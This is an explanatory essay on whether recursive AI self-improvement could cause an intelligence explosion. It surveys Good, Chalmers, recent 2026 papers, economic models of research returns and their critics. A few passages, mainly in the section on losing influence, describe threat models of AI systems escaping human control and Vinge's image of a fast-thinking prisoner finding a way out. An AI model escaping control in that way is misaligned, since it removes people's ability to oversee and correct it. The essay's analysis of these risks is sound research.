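# Will an intelligence explosion leave humanity far behind? The argument and the strongest replies

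## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The intelligence explosion hypothesis holds that once AI systems are good enough at AI research, each generation will build a better one, and that a run of such generations would carry machine ability far past the human level. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) named the idea in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper mostly about memory, meaning and artificial neural networks. He imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would be "left far behind". People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was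 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this condition when they quote the passage.

Adapted to present-day AI, the argument has five steps:

1. AI systems come to match people at AI research.
2. Their research produces better AI systems.
3. The better systems do still better research, and the loop speeds up instead of fading.
4. The systems' abilities go far beyond the human range.
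5. People can no longer keep up.

Good's own version is shorter. It starts with a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, so people are behind from the start and the explosion only widens the gap. He barely argued for the fifth step. He thought such a machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and he mentioned that humanity might become redundant. In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) objected that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

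Good asserted the third step with the word "unquestionably" but gave no reason why each round of improvement should be as large or as quick as the one before. Much of the later dispute is about whether it would be. He also thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. The failure of that forecast is evidence that he underestimated how hard the first step would be. It is much weaker evidence about the improvement loop, which could not start until such a machine existed.

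### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part was false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His premises, each with the proviso that no "defeater" such as a disaster gets in the way, are these:

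1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after that.

"Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades, a far more relaxed timetable than the months that people now discuss.

Chalmers argued for the first premise, which Good had assumed. He reasoned that the brain is a machine, so engineers should in time be able to emulate it. He also reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it too. He said human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

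The second premise deals with the possibility that people build a machine as clever as themselves but then cannot build a cleverer one. Chalmers answered with the idea of an extendible method, which its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible. Neither is copying a brain more and more exactly, since a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. Machine learning looks extendible because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

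The third premise is Good's loop with its hidden assumption made explicit. The assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The steps add up to superintelligence if the thesis holds, but may not if it fails. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the next 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even over endless generations, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the loop itself, but he found the thesis plausible. He noted that small differences in design ability between people can decide whether anyone builds a computer at all.

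He also showed that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. It requires a capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, and a correlation between that capacity and others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. The correlation is an extra assumption, and an explosion in programming skill alone would be a much smaller event.

Defeaters are anything that keeps a system from using its capacity to build a better one, such as disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Chalmers concluded only that it would follow if there were no defeaters. He expected the most likely defeaters to be motivational, with people or machines choosing not to go on. He also counted resource shortages as defeaters, while granting that the line between an unfavourable circumstance and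 a missing capacity is blurry. That classification matters more now than it did in 2010. If a shortage of chips stalled the loop, his conclusion would remain true even though there would be no explosion.

### The warning of September 2026

The most prominent recent statement of the argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It warns policymakers that automating AI research and development could compress years of advances into months or less. Its twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft. The company authors know more than outsiders about how AI research now runs, but their employers also have something to gain when people believe that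 AI is about to become very powerful.

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and this workforce builds better systems that enlarge it again. They focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years.

The AI workforce could be very large. By one estimate, OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's eight-hour day of work. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. With a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as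 today's do. It also measures the number of workers rather than how much they would discover, and 20 million researchers who share one stock of chips may spend a lot of time waiting to run their experiments.

Chan and colleagues themselves list such frictions: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs of three months or more. They call the evidence preliminary and partly indirect, and conclude only that an explosion is consistent with it. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, a report for the news site Axios, Olson (2026) at one point changes the paper's "could" to "will", but also notes that the authors consider the outcome far from certain. Chan and colleagues want governments to track more closely how far companies have automated their research, to have ways to slow or constrain the process,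 and to prepare for its effects.

Investors have begun to act on the idea too. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, and Lilian Weng has joined OpenAI to lead work on recursive self-improvement. The funding is evidence of what investors expect, but not that the loop will accelerate.

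### One phrase, several claims

In the same month, a group of economists and AI researchers found that writers use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. A workable middle definition is that AI systems contribute to the design of better AI systems, which then contribute more. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, so this is happening now, and the important question is how strong the feedback loop is.

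Writers also use "intelligence explosion" in different ways. For Chan and colleagues, it means years of AI progress happening in months. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues consider that impossible because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Other writers include effects beyond AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, describes decades of scientific and technological development compressed into years or months. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) had wanted to keep the term separate from such a general speed-up, since an economy could double every few months on the labour of copied human minds without any machine being smarter than a person.

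An intelligence explosion, in the sense closest to Good's, is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that they become far more capable than humans. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in a mathematical model is better called singular growth.

With the words separated, four claims come apart, and none of them implies the next.

*AI can do AI research.* Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable when AI alone can make improvements at least equal to those human researchers make at the same cost. Companies might still employ people because regulation requires it or organisations change slowly.

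*AI does all AI research.* Full automation need not make progress accelerate. In a laboratory with no human researchers, where every software improvement adds to the machine workforce, progress still slows down if the difficulty of further improvements grows faster than the workforce. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly make this point against Good. In their models, progress can also accelerate before full automation if the feedback loop is strong enough.

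Progress shows *self-sustaining acceleration* if it keeps speeding up while human labour and computing power are held fixed. AI companies have been adding staff and chips rapidly, and a speed-up that depends on those additions does not qualify. Chan and colleagues consider self-sustaining acceleration necessary for the software-driven explosion they describe.

*Growth is singular.* In the simplest equations, where the strength of the loop never changes, self-sustaining acceleration runs to infinity, but real loops weaken. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. This would produce "growth spurts", which end when the parts that AI helps less begin to limit progress or the parts it helps more hit a ceiling. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only double in efficiency. Still, a spurt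 might put machines far beyond people before it hit a ceiling, so the absence of singular growth is little comfort.

Economists describe the strength of a feedback loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. Suppose that 1 per cent better algorithms made AI systems 0.5 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capable systems raised the rate of algorithmic discovery by 0.8 per cent. Multiplying the two elasticities gives 0.4, so 1 per cent better algorithms would raise the rate of algorithmic discovery by 0.4 per cent.

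Whether these numbers fall as the loop repeats depends largely on whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. Inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other, as a machine programmer may replace a human one, and complements when more of one is worth little without more of the other. If ideas and experiments are strong complements, a laboratory with a thousand times more ideas but the same number of chips to test them on gains little. The chips are then a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits the whole process no matter how fast the rest becomes.

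### Four ways of being left behind

"Left far behind" also covers several conditions, which can arrive separately.

People fall behind in *ability* when machines can do things that no person can. This gap may be very uneven. Chan and colleagues allow that systems could be superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. The loop requires only the narrow kind, so it could speed up without progress elsewhere speeding up as much.

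Humanity could also fall behind in *speed* alone. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He still thought speed was dangerous by itself, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards will probably find a way out. Institutions can also be too slow. Chan and colleagues observe that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one at a time.

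A loss of *understanding* means that people can no longer tell how the systems work or whether their results are sound. It could come early, because programmers who stop reading the code their AI systems write no longer know how it works, even if any of them could have written it. Chan and colleagues fear that people who participate less in AI research will lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find its faults.

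*Influence* over events is what most people worry about, and it follows least directly from the rest. Ministers direct experts who know far more than they do, and this mostly works because ministers can get second opinions and dismiss people. Good's word "docile" leaves open whether anything similar would work with AI systems far more capable than any expert. Chan and colleagues describe two different ways of losing influence. AI systems might escape human control, or a few people might use obedient systems to escape the checks that others place on them, and so leave the rest of humanity behind.

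Even without an explosion, machines could eventually surpass people through steady progress, and people could gradually hand over decisions along the way. An explosion would take away the time to notice and respond, which is why the third step matters so much.

The strongest replies to the argument are based on either complementarity or architecture. The complementarity claim is that progress needs other inputs, or people themselves, that stay scarce and valuable however capable the machines become. The architecture claim is that the way intelligent systems are built and organised limits what self-improvement can achieve, whether that organisation is inside a single model or across many models, tools and people.

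## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

Good gave no reason to expect the loop to speed up. Chalmers named the assumption that a speed-up requires, but did not measure it. By then, economists had spent years on the related question of why technology does not advance correspondingly faster when companies and governments keep hiring more researchers. One of them, Charles Jones, proposed an equation to explain this in 1995, and most current models of an intelligence explosion adapt it.

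### The standard model

Jones's equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same ability with half the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700. That is about nine and a half doublings in seven years.

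In the equation, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ reflects how well researchers work in parallel. If it were 1, doubling the researchers would double the speed of progress. It is usually lower because people duplicate each other's work. At 0.8, doubling the researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

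Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 29 per cent. Progress in Jones's economy continues only because the population, and with it the number of researchers, keeps growing.

AI could take the place of population growth. If AI systems do all the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. As Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the labour supply is then the computing power devoted to research multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, or L = C·A. Putting this into the equation turns the growth rate into:

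δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Suppose C stays fixed. Doubling A then doubles the workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, but it also makes the next percentage improvement 2^β times as hard. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for growth to speed up as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research.

Two cases show what this means in practice. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

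| Doubling | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 (r = 1.6) | λ = 0.8, β = 1.1 (r = 0.73) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| 3rd | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| 10th | 1.8 months | 78 months |
| First ten together | 56 months | 363 months |
| All doublings together | 64 months | no limit |

Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times more efficient. That takes under five years in the first case and about thirty in the second, where progress slows but never stops completely. In the first case, infinitely many more doublings follow within eight months of the tenth. This is singular growth, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. The equation leaves out delays between generations and any ceiling on efficiency, so it would stop being accurate before month 64.

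Values of r close to 1 give less dramatic results. With λ still at 0.8 and a first doubling of 12 months, ten doublings take eight and a half years if r is 1.07 and a little over eleven if r is 0.95. So how far r is from 1 matters more than whether it is above or below 1. The starting speed also matters a great deal. If a huge AI workforce cut the first doubling from twelve months to one, every later doubling would also take a twelfth as long. Ten doublings would then take under a year even with r at 0.95, although each would take longer than the one before.

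Papers define r differently, so their values can't be compared directly. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β rather than the ratio. In the first case above, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 1.6, although both definitions put the threshold at 1.

### Estimates of r

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but researchers can get their ratio from two growth rates. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the equation balances only when β times the growth rate of efficiency equals λ times the growth rate of effort. So r is the first growth rate divided by the second. If efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

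Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r for computer chess in 2024 and got 0.83, a little below the threshold. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined several areas of machine learning and computer science in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measuring research effort by the number of human researchers in each field. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, with r somewhere between 1 and 4. If so, the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months on the same chips. Two other pairs, Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, estimated r for particular kinds of AI the same year.

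The newest estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Earlier work mostly measured the computing power needed to train a model, but Tadepalli argues that how many AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power each one uses. He therefore relies mainly on the falling price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions with freely downloadable models. Combining this with three estimates based on training, he estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

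| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

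Most central estimates of r are above 1, and every range includes values above 1, but most ranges also include values below it. Part of the problem is that published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. Research effort is just as hard to measure. Headcount leaves out the chips that researchers used for experiments, and if the supply of those chips grew faster than the staff and contributed to the improvements, the true r is lower. The method also assumes steady growth, although laboratories began hiring much faster after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Most importantly, the estimates are based on past improvements made by human researchers, so an r of 1.5 over the past decade might not hold through the next thousandfold gain.

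Tadepalli also objects to treating research labour as a simple quantity. In the standard model, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students, or of mediocre AI systems, would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead splits research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. The two kinds of task are complements, so the human ones become a bottleneck as the rest get cheaper. An explosion then requires both an r above 1 and AI taking over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

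Tadepalli estimates a second return for this condition, which also has to exceed 1, at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. He starts from the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He treats the length of a research task as its difficulty, and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. Length is a crude measure of difficulty, because choosing a promising research direction may take an hour and still be harder for a machine than a week of programming.

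Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. The result depends heavily on the speed of efficiency progress. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. On this model, a good measurement of how quickly the leading companies' algorithms are improving would reduce the uncertainty more than all the other missing data together.

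Even if software r is below 1, a wider loop could still produce acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between fields of research and from a richer economy that can pay for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, full automation of software research plus 5 per cent automation elsewhere produces singular growth within six years. An earlier qualitative piece, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, put the chance that software feedback alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent. It gave about 65 per cent for better chip technology alone and 80 per cent for making more chips. Those are educated guesses, and the hardware loops are slower.

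### The case for strong returns

The standard model accounts for the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. Ord points out that this makes it a model of an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks it is something of a lower bound because the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

That second kind of improvement was Yudkowsky's subject in 2013. He asked what the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" are: how much more thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. As a simple example of a process that feeds on itself, he took the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. What mattered there was a number k, the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron led. Fermi brought k up to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two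 minutes until he shut the reactor down. (A constant k above 1 gives doublings of equal length, whereas an r above 1 makes each doubling shorter than the last.)

Yudkowsky described what low returns would look like in his "intelligence fizzle" scenario. Engineers build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of such machines achieve only slightly more than one would. He argued that human evolution is evidence against low returns. If each step up in intelligence required exponentially more effort, evolution should have needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not.

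This is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky called his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though he reached much the same conclusion after a longer analysis. Elapsed time is a poor measure of how strong natural selection was. People looking back at their own ancestry also see a lineage that led to people, so the ascent would look fairly smooth even if most lineages got stuck. And how hard it was to improve an ape's brain may have little to do with how hard it is to improve a system already far beyond human ability.

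Yudkowsky's other argument is better. Farming, science and computers have all produced compounding gains, but humans could never use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms, whereas an AI system could make the equivalent improvements to itself. Past growth rates come from a world without this feedback loop, so they may be a poor guide to a world with it. This is a reason to expect higher returns than in human history, but it doesn't establish how much higher. Yudkowsky himself presented the size of the returns as an open problem and wanted each side to state which historical observations would prove its view wrong.

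The standard model may also overstate how much adding researchers speeds up progress, which weakens the case for treating it as a lower bound. It keeps λ constant however many researchers there are, so a doubling from 10 million to 20 million speeds up progress by the same proportion as a doubling from 10 to 20. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test the improvements, and some of those steps have to wait for others.

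Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully be done at the same time. Better tools for dividing and recombining work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, can raise this ceiling. If it rises as fast as the workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion comes later, and if it rises slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate but the rate doesn't keep rising. An r below 1 therefore still rules out a software explosion in Trammell's model, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

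### Harder ideas in other industries

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis are implausible. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may reach the human level, but he denies that growth would keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have offered little.

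Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are deeper and warier. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. Thorstad's main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

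Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, which is what a β above zero means, and hardly anyone who models an intelligence explosion disagrees. He adds that even a small rate of diminishing returns becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement, but the workforce compounds too. In the first case in the table above, ten doublings make further progress 32 times as hard, but they also give the laboratory 1,024 times as many researchers, who do 256 times as much useful work after allowing for duplication. Growth ends up eight times as fast. With β at 1.1, the same ten doublings make progress about 2,000 times as hard, and growth falls to an eighth of its original rate. Both cases have diminishing returns, so we cannot tell from diminishing returns alone which case we are in.

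The chip industry is a clear example. Moore's law produced about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5, higher than any of the estimates for AI software. Chips are Thorstad's best example against an explosion, but this figure suggests that their returns were several times higher than an explosion requires. Drug discovery and farming look much less favourable, and AI research could resemble either of them more than chips.

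He also anticipates the reply that AI researchers may differ from human ones. He concedes that machines may cope better with a growing stock of knowledge, but argues that easy ideas run out no matter who is looking for them. Recent events in mathematics count against this. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who observes that AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Patel thinks AI systems find easy gains that people had missed because they combine great persistence with an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Which ideas are hard to find seems to depend partly on who is looking. AI researchers could therefore make a burst of discoveries when they first arrive, but the supply of ideas would still be finite, and β would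 matter again once they had found the ones that were easy for them.

Patel expects AI research to follow the same pattern as mathematics because progress in both is easy to check. One critic objects that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system cannot cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These measures are useful but weaker than a mathematical proof, because a model can get better at predicting text without improving as much at everything else people want from it.

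### The Intel example

If returns in the chip industry were so high, and chip designers used computers, why was there no explosion? The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam uses this case to argue against an intelligence explosion. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an essay on Magnus Vinding's website, quotes his description of how Intel uses large teams of people and computers to design its next chips. Faster chips make the design computers more powerful, which helps with the next generation. The essay adds that computers already do calculations no person could, and that these calculations are essential in nearly every field of technology. Superhuman abilities have been helping to build better ones for decades, and the result has been steady growth.

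Yudkowsky answered a version of this argument in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a blog post written before 2018. He asked how much Moore's law would slow down if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they received sealed computers from 2018, which they could use but not take apart. In effect, he was asking about the elasticity of chip progress with respect to computing power. One reader replied in the post's discussion that the real bottleneck was getting ever smaller circuits to work reliably, which more desktop computing power would do little to solve.

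In the model's terms, Intel never satisfied L = C·A, because a chip with twice as many transistors did not give the company twice as many engineers. Computers and engineers were complements, and the number of engineers grew only as fast as Intel could hire them, so even a high r would not have made progress accelerate. The example shows that a self-improving process can run for decades without accelerating while people do an essential part of the work. It is much weaker evidence about a process that no longer needs people.

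How far it applies to AI companies therefore depends on how much they still resemble Intel. The resemblance is considerable at present, because people still choose research directions and judge results. But progress could speed up before the resemblance disappears completely, since in Tadepalli's model progress can accelerate even though AI never takes over every research task.

### From computing power to ability

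Thorstad's other main objection is that large improvements in hardware and software produce only small improvements in ability. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power had grown exponentially in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, while performance in each had grown only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence always grows this much more slowly than hardware and software, it can grow exponentially only if they improve much faster than exponentially.

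Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, calculates that Good's loop would produce growth barely faster than linear if a machine's intelligence improved at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, as the chess record suggests it might. Whether designing AI systems is like chess in this way depends on how hard the design problem is. The centre finds such diminishing returns very plausible but doesn't claim to know.

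The objection works against anyone who measures intelligence by counting transistors. It is weaker against the standard model, in which a thousandfold rise in A means a thousand times as many workers of the same quality. In that model, the loop can accelerate because the number of workers grows, even if their ability doesn't. The objection does challenge the next step, from a vast number of AI researchers to machines of vastly greater ability.

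Calling progress "linear" can mislead, because a measure can rise in a straight line while machines leave people far behind. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which the same gap in points always means the same odds of winning. Linear gains on that scale took chess programs from beating beginners to easily beating every world champion. The shape of the curve depends on the choice of scale as much as on the machine.

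Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, is now a candidate. According to figures cited by Tadepalli, it doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onwards. But it only partly meets the challenge, because the tasks are mostly software tasks rather than a test of intelligence in general, and because spending on computing power also grew exponentially over the same period. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the time horizon's growth to better algorithms.

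Thorstad has stronger arguments against the two best-known philosophical defences. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of the computer, which Alan Turing helped to invent and an average person could not have. As Thorstad says, this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but no good at designing machines.

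Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagined a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, and cited Moore's law to argue that this was realistic. Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold. He is right, but that rise is small compared with the millionfold gain in transistors, so his argument depends on his other point, that intelligence did not also grow a millionfold.

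### How far short the loop may be

Naam returned to the subject in September 2026 with a long essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith, who published the essay on his economics blog, sums up the reasons. AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process. Each increase in ability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last. Faster progress will take exponentially more chips and money, and progress was not yet showing any sign of speeding up.

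The factor of five to ten is much larger than the shortfall Cunningham and colleagues found. Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites their model, but their own rough calibration put the feedback less than a factor of two below the threshold and found that it was strengthening. When two analyses that draw on the same model differ this much, the result evidently depends heavily on the data and on how the analyst measures ability.

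Some of Naam's reasons are stronger than others. Diminishing returns and rising costs are real, but like Thorstad's examples, they are compatible with an r above or below 1. The same is true of the evidence from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, two economists whose work Smith describes. They find that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of it has become more expensive, and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely than if ideas were getting easier to find, but doesn't rule one out. The better evidence is that AI can automate only short pieces of research, which shows that today's laboratories are still far from the model's L = C·A. But this evidence will go out of date soonest, because the pieces keep getting longer.

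The claim that nothing was speeding up has held up worst. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic, based partly on the company's private data, which found that progress there had accelerated in late 2025 for reasons other than faster growth in computing power for training. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Smith notes that outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The acceleration also may not be self-sustaining, since Anthropic was still adding staff and chips. Naam had allowed for being wrong, and remarked that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

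## How quickly one generation can build the next, and where growth would stop

In the standard model, AI improves continuously, and each gain in efficiency immediately enlarges the AI workforce. In practice, laboratories improve their systems in steps. They have to find a better method, train a new model with it, then test and deploy that model before their research speeds up. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement in determining whether growth can be singular.

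He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl gets louder in steps. These steps are too short to hear, and a smooth equation describes them well enough. In AI development the steps can last months or years, and the smooth equation gives the wrong answer about whether growth becomes infinite.

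### Doublings that take half as long each time

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff built one of the first models of the loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The computing power a dollar could buy was then doubling about every four years, and he assumed that the pace depended on the number of computer scientists. Adding machines equal to the whole profession would cut the doubling time to two years. As computing got cheaper, people could buy more machine researchers, who would shorten the doubling time again. In his equations, the research community became infinitely large after anywhere from under 5 years to over 21, depending on how much people spent on the machines.

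In Ord's simpler version, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The digital researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But the model is already unrealistic by the twentieth doubling, when the researchers would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture it and move onto it in two minutes.

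Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months. The table shows computing speed as a multiple of its starting level.

| Time since the start | No minimum | Three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 | 8 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

The two versions are identical until three months before the supposed singularity. After that, the version with a minimum grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year, which is extremely fast but never infinite.

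### What singular growth requires

Ord turns this into a theorem. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth trip around the loop takes, and ΔAₙ the amount that it adds to ability A. Growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound

A singularity requires both that the trip times add up to a finite total and that the improvements add up to infinity. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date, so ability is still finite on that date, however large each finite improvement is. If the improvements add up to a finite total, ability never passes a fixed limit, even after endless trips. If both conditions hold, infinitely many trips finish by some date, and ability passes every level before then.

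Any minimum generation time breaks the first condition. So does a generation time that shrinks towards zero too slowly, as the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) found in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that computers do all the research and varied how much their growing knowledge speeds them up. If speed rises in proportion to knowledge, the nth step takes 1/n as long as the first. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, and knowledge grows only exponentially. If speed rises with the square of knowledge, the sum is 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + …, which never exceeds 1.65. If the first step took two years, a singularity would then follow about 3.3 years after the start.

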